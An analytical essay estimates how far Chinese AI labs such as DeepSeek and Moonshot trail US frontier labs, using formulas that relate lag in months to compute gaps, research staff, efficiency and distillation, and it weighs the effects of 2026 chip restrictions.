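The last two rows differ because a lab that trains smaller models can also run smaller experiments. With a twentieth of the leader's chips and models a tenth of the size, it can run half as many experiments as the leader when each lab tests at the size of its own models. This resembles DeepSeek's position, since V4-Pro's pre-training took perhaps an eighth to a seventeenth of the compute used for the largest US models. Even if researchers can't replace compute at all, DeepSeek may do well at research on models the size of its own, but it would fall much further behind if it tested ideas at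 the leaders' scale.

The first row suggests that DeepSeek should hire, but that result depends on the equal weights. Spending gives a rough check on those weights. If a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants, an input's share of the lab's budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Before spring 2026 DeepSeek had at most 10,000 chips, which would cost about $175 million a year to rent at $2 an hour. Paying 300 researchers $150,000 each would cost $45 million. Compute would then be about 80% of the total, so 10% more chips would add about 8% to research effort and 10% more people about 2%.

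With those shares, compute remains the tighter limit even at $\sigma = 2.58$, where doubling the chips would raise effort by 78% and doubling the staff would raise it by 18%. Senior researchers earn far more than $150,000, and some of the chips serve users, but doubling the pay bill still leaves compute at about two-thirds of spending. DeepSeek also can't buy all the chips it wants, so chips are probably worth more to it than their share of spending suggests. The same could be true of the few people who can lead a large training run, which would strengthen the case that talent is the limit.

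Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a related calculation for the whole field in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. When compute is the only input to research, halving its growth halves the growth in task length. When they add researchers as a second input, with $\sigma = 1$, the growth in task length still falls by about 45%.

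### Labs with plenty of chips

The labs with the most chips don't always have the best models, and Meta is the clearest example. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, and it reportedly discussed abandoning the largest, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. Meta then hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs. According to 智能涌现, Mark Zuckerberg took homemade soup to OpenAI researchers he wanted to hire.

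At the end of 2025, Meta's lab had about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek had the following May. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the results of Meta's hiring spree an open question. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so more than a year of very high pay and abundant chips has not put Meta in front. Meta probably lacked a team that had already built leading models together, which is hard to assemble by hiring one person at a time. This supports Liang's worry about stability, but Meta is only one company, and poor management would look much the same from outside.

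Google had even more chips than Meta and also had staffing problems. According to 财经故事荟, Axios reported that Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro partly because of low morale and departures. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other leading researchers to start a company. xAI's Grok models were weak for the compute that went into them, which also suggests that researchers can be the limit, although nobody outside the company knows why the models were weak.

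None of this shows that researchers are DeepSeek's main limit. If researchers and compute are complements, Meta can be limited more by researchers while DeepSeek is limited more by compute.

### When AI does some of the research

AI models now write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, and they need chips to do it. Whitfill and Wu represent this by adding AI researchers to the human ones:

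$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

Here $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute for running AI models, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $c$ is the compute needed to run one AI system that works as well as a person. A lab with more chips can therefore also have more researchers.

Suppose the leader in the earlier example uses its chips to add AI systems worth 300 researchers, while the smaller lab, with a twentieth of the chips, adds 15. At $\sigma = 2.58$, the smaller lab's research effort falls from 41% of the leader's to 20%. As AI takes over more of the work, it approaches 5%, the ratio of their chips. At $\sigma = 0$, it was already 5% for a lab working at the leader's scale, so nothing changes. AI research assistance therefore hurts a compute-constrained lab most if researchers can replace compute, because the lab could otherwise have kept up by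 hiring.

The example overstates the present effect, because no AI system yet replaces a researcher completely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do limit the value of adding more AI. Liang told investors that AI already helps DeepSeek's research a great deal, but only when working with people. His first goal for the next model is now to make it useful to DeepSeek's own developers.

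US labs are moving quickly in the same direction. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though it gave no starting figure. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. People tend to overestimate such gains, and faster coding doesn't speed up a project that is waiting for chips.

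A better test for a lab that is short of chips is whether AI can get more out of each experiment. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight research problems, and a separate AI system wrote the code for both. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results 2.3 times as fast on the same hardware (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks had quick feedback and were easy to check, so the gain could be much smaller in large training runs.

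If every lab had access to Opus 5.5, the ratio between them would not change, but a lab that could use only its own models would lose ground. The speed advantage in TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a model seven months behind, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is estimated to be, would be about five times slower than the best one. Such a model would be worse than a human expert today, so the lab would do better to let its researchers choose the experiments. The leader's advantage would then be about 2.3 times, growing towards five if the trend continued. The trend may not continue, since the quality of the models' final results, measured without regard to compute, has doubled only about every 15 months. Chinese labs have also found ways to use American models, so their disadvantage depends partly on how well US companies can block their access.

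## Adding the inputs up for one lab

The estimates so far are in months, FLOP, dollars and people, so an analyst can't add them directly. But an analyst can convert a lag in months into a ratio of effective compute and compare that with the gap in raw compute. The raw gap is usually larger. The difference is the extra capability the lab gets from each unit of compute, which must come from distillation, better methods and better data.

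### From months to a ratio

Suppose that the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, and that a lab's best model is as good as the leaders' best was $t$ years ago. The leaders then have $g^t$ times the lab's effective compute. If they also have $R$ times its raw compute, the formula $E = A \times C$ gives

$$\frac{A_{\text{lab}}}{A_{\text{leader}}} = \frac{R}{g^{t}}$$

The right-hand side is the remainder, the part of the raw gap that efficiency has to explain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms is close to most of the estimates for pre-training and to the three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares. Multiplying the two rates gives a $g$ of about 15.

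| Lag | Leaders' advantage in effective compute | Remainder with a 10-fold raw gap | Remainder with a 20-fold raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 7 months | 4.9 times | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 15 times | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 18 months | 58 times | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A remainder of 1 means the lab is as efficient as the leaders, and a remainder below 1 means it is less efficient. The bottom two rows are the relevant ones for DeepSeek. If Liang Wenfeng was right about both the compute (a twentieth of the leaders') and the lag (12 to 18 months), DeepSeek would be at most 1.3 times as efficient as the US labs and possibly much less efficient.

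Solving for the lag in months gives

$$\text{lag} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(R/a)}{\ln g}$$

where $a$ is the lab's efficiency relative to the leaders'. At equal efficiency, a 10-fold gap in compute means a lag of about 10 months, and a 20-fold gap means about 13. Doubling either the lab's compute or its efficiency takes about three months off the lag.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a worked case

V4-Pro's pre-training used perhaps an eighth to a seventeenth of the compute behind the largest US models, and CAISI put the model about eight months behind. Over eight months, $g^t$ is 6.1, and dividing the compute gap by that leaves a remainder of 1.3 to 2.8. With no efficiency advantage, DeepSeek would have been 9 to 13 months behind, so efficiency has shortened its lag by one to five months.

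The weak point is the size of the US models, which nobody outside those companies knows. A reader commenting on the essay *On Kimi K3* guessed from Anthropic's prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. With the same amount of training text, those sizes would make the raw gap 13 to 27 times and the remainder 2.2 to 4.4. If GPT-5.5 has the 3 trillion total parameters that scaling01 reports, and the same share of them is active as in Kimi K3, the remainder is 0.4 and DeepSeek is less efficient than OpenAI.

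One check doesn't use the 2026 models. CAISI found V4-Pro about level with GPT-5, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 6.8 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Eight months of ordinary progress in algorithms, at 3 times a year, explains a factor of 2.1, which leaves a factor of 3.3 unexplained. But V4-Pro's figure excludes post-training, and GPT-5's presumably includes it. If post-training added 50% to V4-Pro's compute, the unexplained factor would drop to 2.2.

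Another check is to compare models that used about the same amount of compute. The table does this with scores and compute figures from the same Epoch AI data. It converts points into efficiency by counting 14 ECI points, the leaders' yearly gain, as a 15-fold increase in effective compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Efficiency compared with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
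| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 140.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 142.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.8 | 2.7 |

The error ranges on the three scores overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away. Still, this check doesn't depend on guessing the size of a secret model, and it gives a similar answer. DeepSeek probably gets 1.5 to 3 times as much capability from its compute as the leaders do from theirs.

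### What could fill the remainder

Distillation alone could fill the gap. The working estimate was that it gives a lab that trains its own large models a gain of 1.5 to 3 times, with the lower half of that range more likely for V4. At a gain of 1.5 times, distillation would account for about two months of DeepSeek's position.

DeepSeek's own methods may also explain part of the remainder, since V3 was either on the trend for algorithms or up to three times ahead of it. Tuning to public benchmarks may explain some too, because it makes the measured lag too short. If the true lag is two months longer than the measured one, the remainder falls by a factor of 1.6. Multiplying a plausible value for each explanation (1.5 for distillation, 2 for methods and 1.6 for tuning) gives 4.8, which is more than the remainder in most versions of the calculation. The three can therefore account for the remainder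 without a secret technique or a hidden training run, but it is hard to tell which of them are smaller than these values suggest.

Some popular explanations don't belong in this sum. A lab that follows others can skip many experiments, as Epoch AI notes, but this saves research compute and doesn't shrink the final run. In Interconnects' essay on Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert lists having few users to serve among the things that make Chinese labs hard to judge. Serving few users changes how a lab divides its chips, but not how much capability it gets from each FLOP.

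### How the calculation goes wrong

The most common mistake is to use the ratio of two labs' chip fleets instead of the ratio of their final training runs. The growth rate of 5 times a year describes training runs, so $R$ must compare training runs too. OpenAI had about 87 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 as DeepSeek had the following May. Putting 87 into the formula with an eight-month lag gives a remainder of 14, which would make DeepSeek by far the most efficient lab. Most of that 14 comes from chips that OpenAI uses for experiments and customers.

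It is also easy to count the same algorithmic gains twice. The factor of 3 in $g$ already covers what the whole field learns in a year. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain between Kimi K2 and K3 is within that factor, so it can't also explain why Moonshot is ahead of where its compute would put it. MIRI's catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year cause a similar problem because they include some gains from distillation, which are part of what the remainder is supposed to measure. With a 20-fold gap and a seven-month lag, using these rates cuts the remainder from 4.1 to between 1.6 and 0.7, so little or nothing seems left to explain.

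Even without these mistakes, the answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. For the same lab, the remainder is 5.2 if algorithms improve by a factor of 2 a year, and 2.0 if they improve by a factor of 10, which is Epoch AI's rate and includes post-training.

The choice of leader also matters. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 (148.2 against 147.4) with about a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4. The comparison mostly shows that Grok 4 performed poorly for the compute it used.

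The lag also has to be based on past progress, not a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind at release. The same analysis included a forecast that Chinese models would take 11 months to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview. For a lab with a 20-fold gap, using 11 months in the formula instead of 5.3 would cut the remainder from 6 to 1.7.

Finally, the formula assumes that the leaders keep growing at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that growth at the top labs may slow once they use most of the world's AI chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power of training runs grew only that fast, $g$ would fall to 7.5, and an equally efficient lab that still had a twentieth of the leaders' compute would be 18 months behind instead of 13.

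### Rival explanations of the catch-up

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't fully make up for having ten times less compute. It expects new methods to favour the rich labs, if anyone, and thinks that copying the leaders' methods doesn't help a small lab enough to close the gap. One economics paper found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, but Epoch AI admits that this isn't directly comparable. A better argument is that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

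That leaves distillation, which Epoch AI guesses narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several. If that factor is three, the formula gives a lag of about five months. This is consistent with the average lags Epoch AI has measured, which are four months for open-weight models in early 2026 and seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could close the rest of the gap.

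Some argue instead that good engineering can offset the shortage. According to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" about a week before Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the whole Western consensus rests on the assumption that computing power determines capability. Lambert thought K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He also thought that distillation had played at most a small part, and that people should now consider it more likely that China could lead outright.

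K3 is weaker evidence for this than it seemed in July. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later. On the assumed token count, pre-training compute rose about sevenfold, and Moonshot reports that efficiency rose 2.5-fold. Effective compute therefore grew about 18-fold, not much more than the leaders' 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of Moonshot's growth came from compute. Compute's share would be more than half even if Moonshot had trained K3 on no more text than K2.

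The benchmark evidence supports this. On launch day, Fortune called K3 a "Mythos-level model" in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3 and estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that a preliminary score put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend, and suggested that its practical performance was about what one would expect for its size.

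The third view is that copying explains most of the catch-up. A US official gave this explanation in the Reuters review that AsiaOne carried. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress depends on US progress, slowing the US models alone might slow everyone, without any treaty. mtslive calls this speculation and offers mostly social media posts as evidence. There is no measure of how much of each foreign release derives from US models, and mtslive asks for one.

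tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US. They single out distillation in the second part, which also includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. This is a sensible division for policy, but it combines copying with compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. (The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low end is well above the tens of thousands a year that Blablová and Rahman suggested for 2024.) If those chips count as "US-derived", a finding that most Chinese progress derives from the US would be consistent with all three explanations.

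### What each view predicts

A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute and three times their efficiency is about five months behind them. The views disagree about what happens to the models it trains after a shock. The figures in months come from the formula, and the rest follows from each view.

| Event | Compute matters most | Engineering can offset it | Copying explains most |
|---|---|---|---|
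| The lab loses half its chips | lag grows to about eight months | lag grows less, as the lab finds savings | little change while it can still copy |
| The lab doubles its chips | lag shrinks to about two months | lag shrinks, and the lab could take the lead | little change, and the lab can't pass its teachers |
| Leading models become inaccessible | lag grows to as much as ten months if distillation was the whole advantage | hardly any change | lag grows quickly and keeps growing |
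| US labs slow down | the lab catches up if its compute keeps growing | the lab catches up and may pass them | the lab slows down too |

The second row is hard to test because the leaders are growing too. A lab has to increase its training compute fivefold each year to keep its lag constant. If its compute only doubles while its relative efficiency stays the same, it falls another four months behind each year. DeepSeek at least doubled its stock of Nvidia chips in spring 2026. On the compute view, that isn't enough to bring its next flagship closer to the frontier than V4-Pro was.

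### What has happened since

No Chinese lab has suddenly received a large supply of leading chips, and the US labs have not slowed down long enough to test the last row. But leading US companies have made distillation harder, and on November 19, 2026, the US restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. A Reuters story in the Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), describes the first effects.

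Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one person familiar with the matter. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. That person's account counts against Beren's June prediction that losing access to Western models wouldn't hamper Chinese labs much. But it is only one anonymous account, and GLM-5.5 would have been difficult anyway because it has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion in Z.ai's existing model.

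Moonshot reportedly began distilling from Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot evidently still finds distillation worth the trouble, which counts against the idea that it hardly matters. But a lab that can switch suppliers has not lost access to leading models, so the third row of the table remains mostly untested. The effect of losing only some suppliers probably also changes over time. Lambert argued in Interconnects in February that Claude was then an unusually valuable teacher model for agentic work, and that this advantage would fade within months as other models improved.

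The chip rule is a cleaner test because Moonshot trains on rented computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. If Moonshot loses all foreign computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. Kimi K4 could then slip to mid-2027.

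The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 also reports, in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026), that computing power inside China can't fill the gap and that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia. At $7.19 an hour for a B300, the recent market price given in The Business Times, the deal would have bought about 21 million chip-hours, nearly three times what K3's pre-training would need on those chips. Moonshot has rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

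A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as before, because the average is the lag on release day plus half the interval. Going from six months to twelve adds three months to the average lag and six to the peak. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. That is only two months more than the estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it seems low if Moonshot loses all its foreign compute.

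So far the reports fit the view that compute matters most and that distillation also helps, but less. But the reports are forecasts from unnamed insiders, and a company hurt by a new rule has reasons to exaggerate the damage while it can still lobby over the licensing terms.

The engineering view also has one new piece of evidence. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on its existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion, which are about three to four times as large. If the engineering view is right, we would expect a saving like this from a lab that couldn't finish its larger model on time. If GLM-5.4 keeps that advantage on private benchmarks, the case for engineering will be much stronger than it was after K3.

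Over the next few months, comparing Moonshot with Alibaba should be more informative than following either lab alone. Alibaba runs its own cloud business, so the rule on foreign data centres should hurt it less than it hurts Moonshot. But by Anthropic's counts, Alibaba took far more from Claude than any other Chinese lab. If compute matters most, Moonshot's lag should grow more than Alibaba's. If copying explains most of the catch-up, Alibaba's lag should grow at least as much as Moonshot's. If engineering can make up for both, neither lab's lag should change much.
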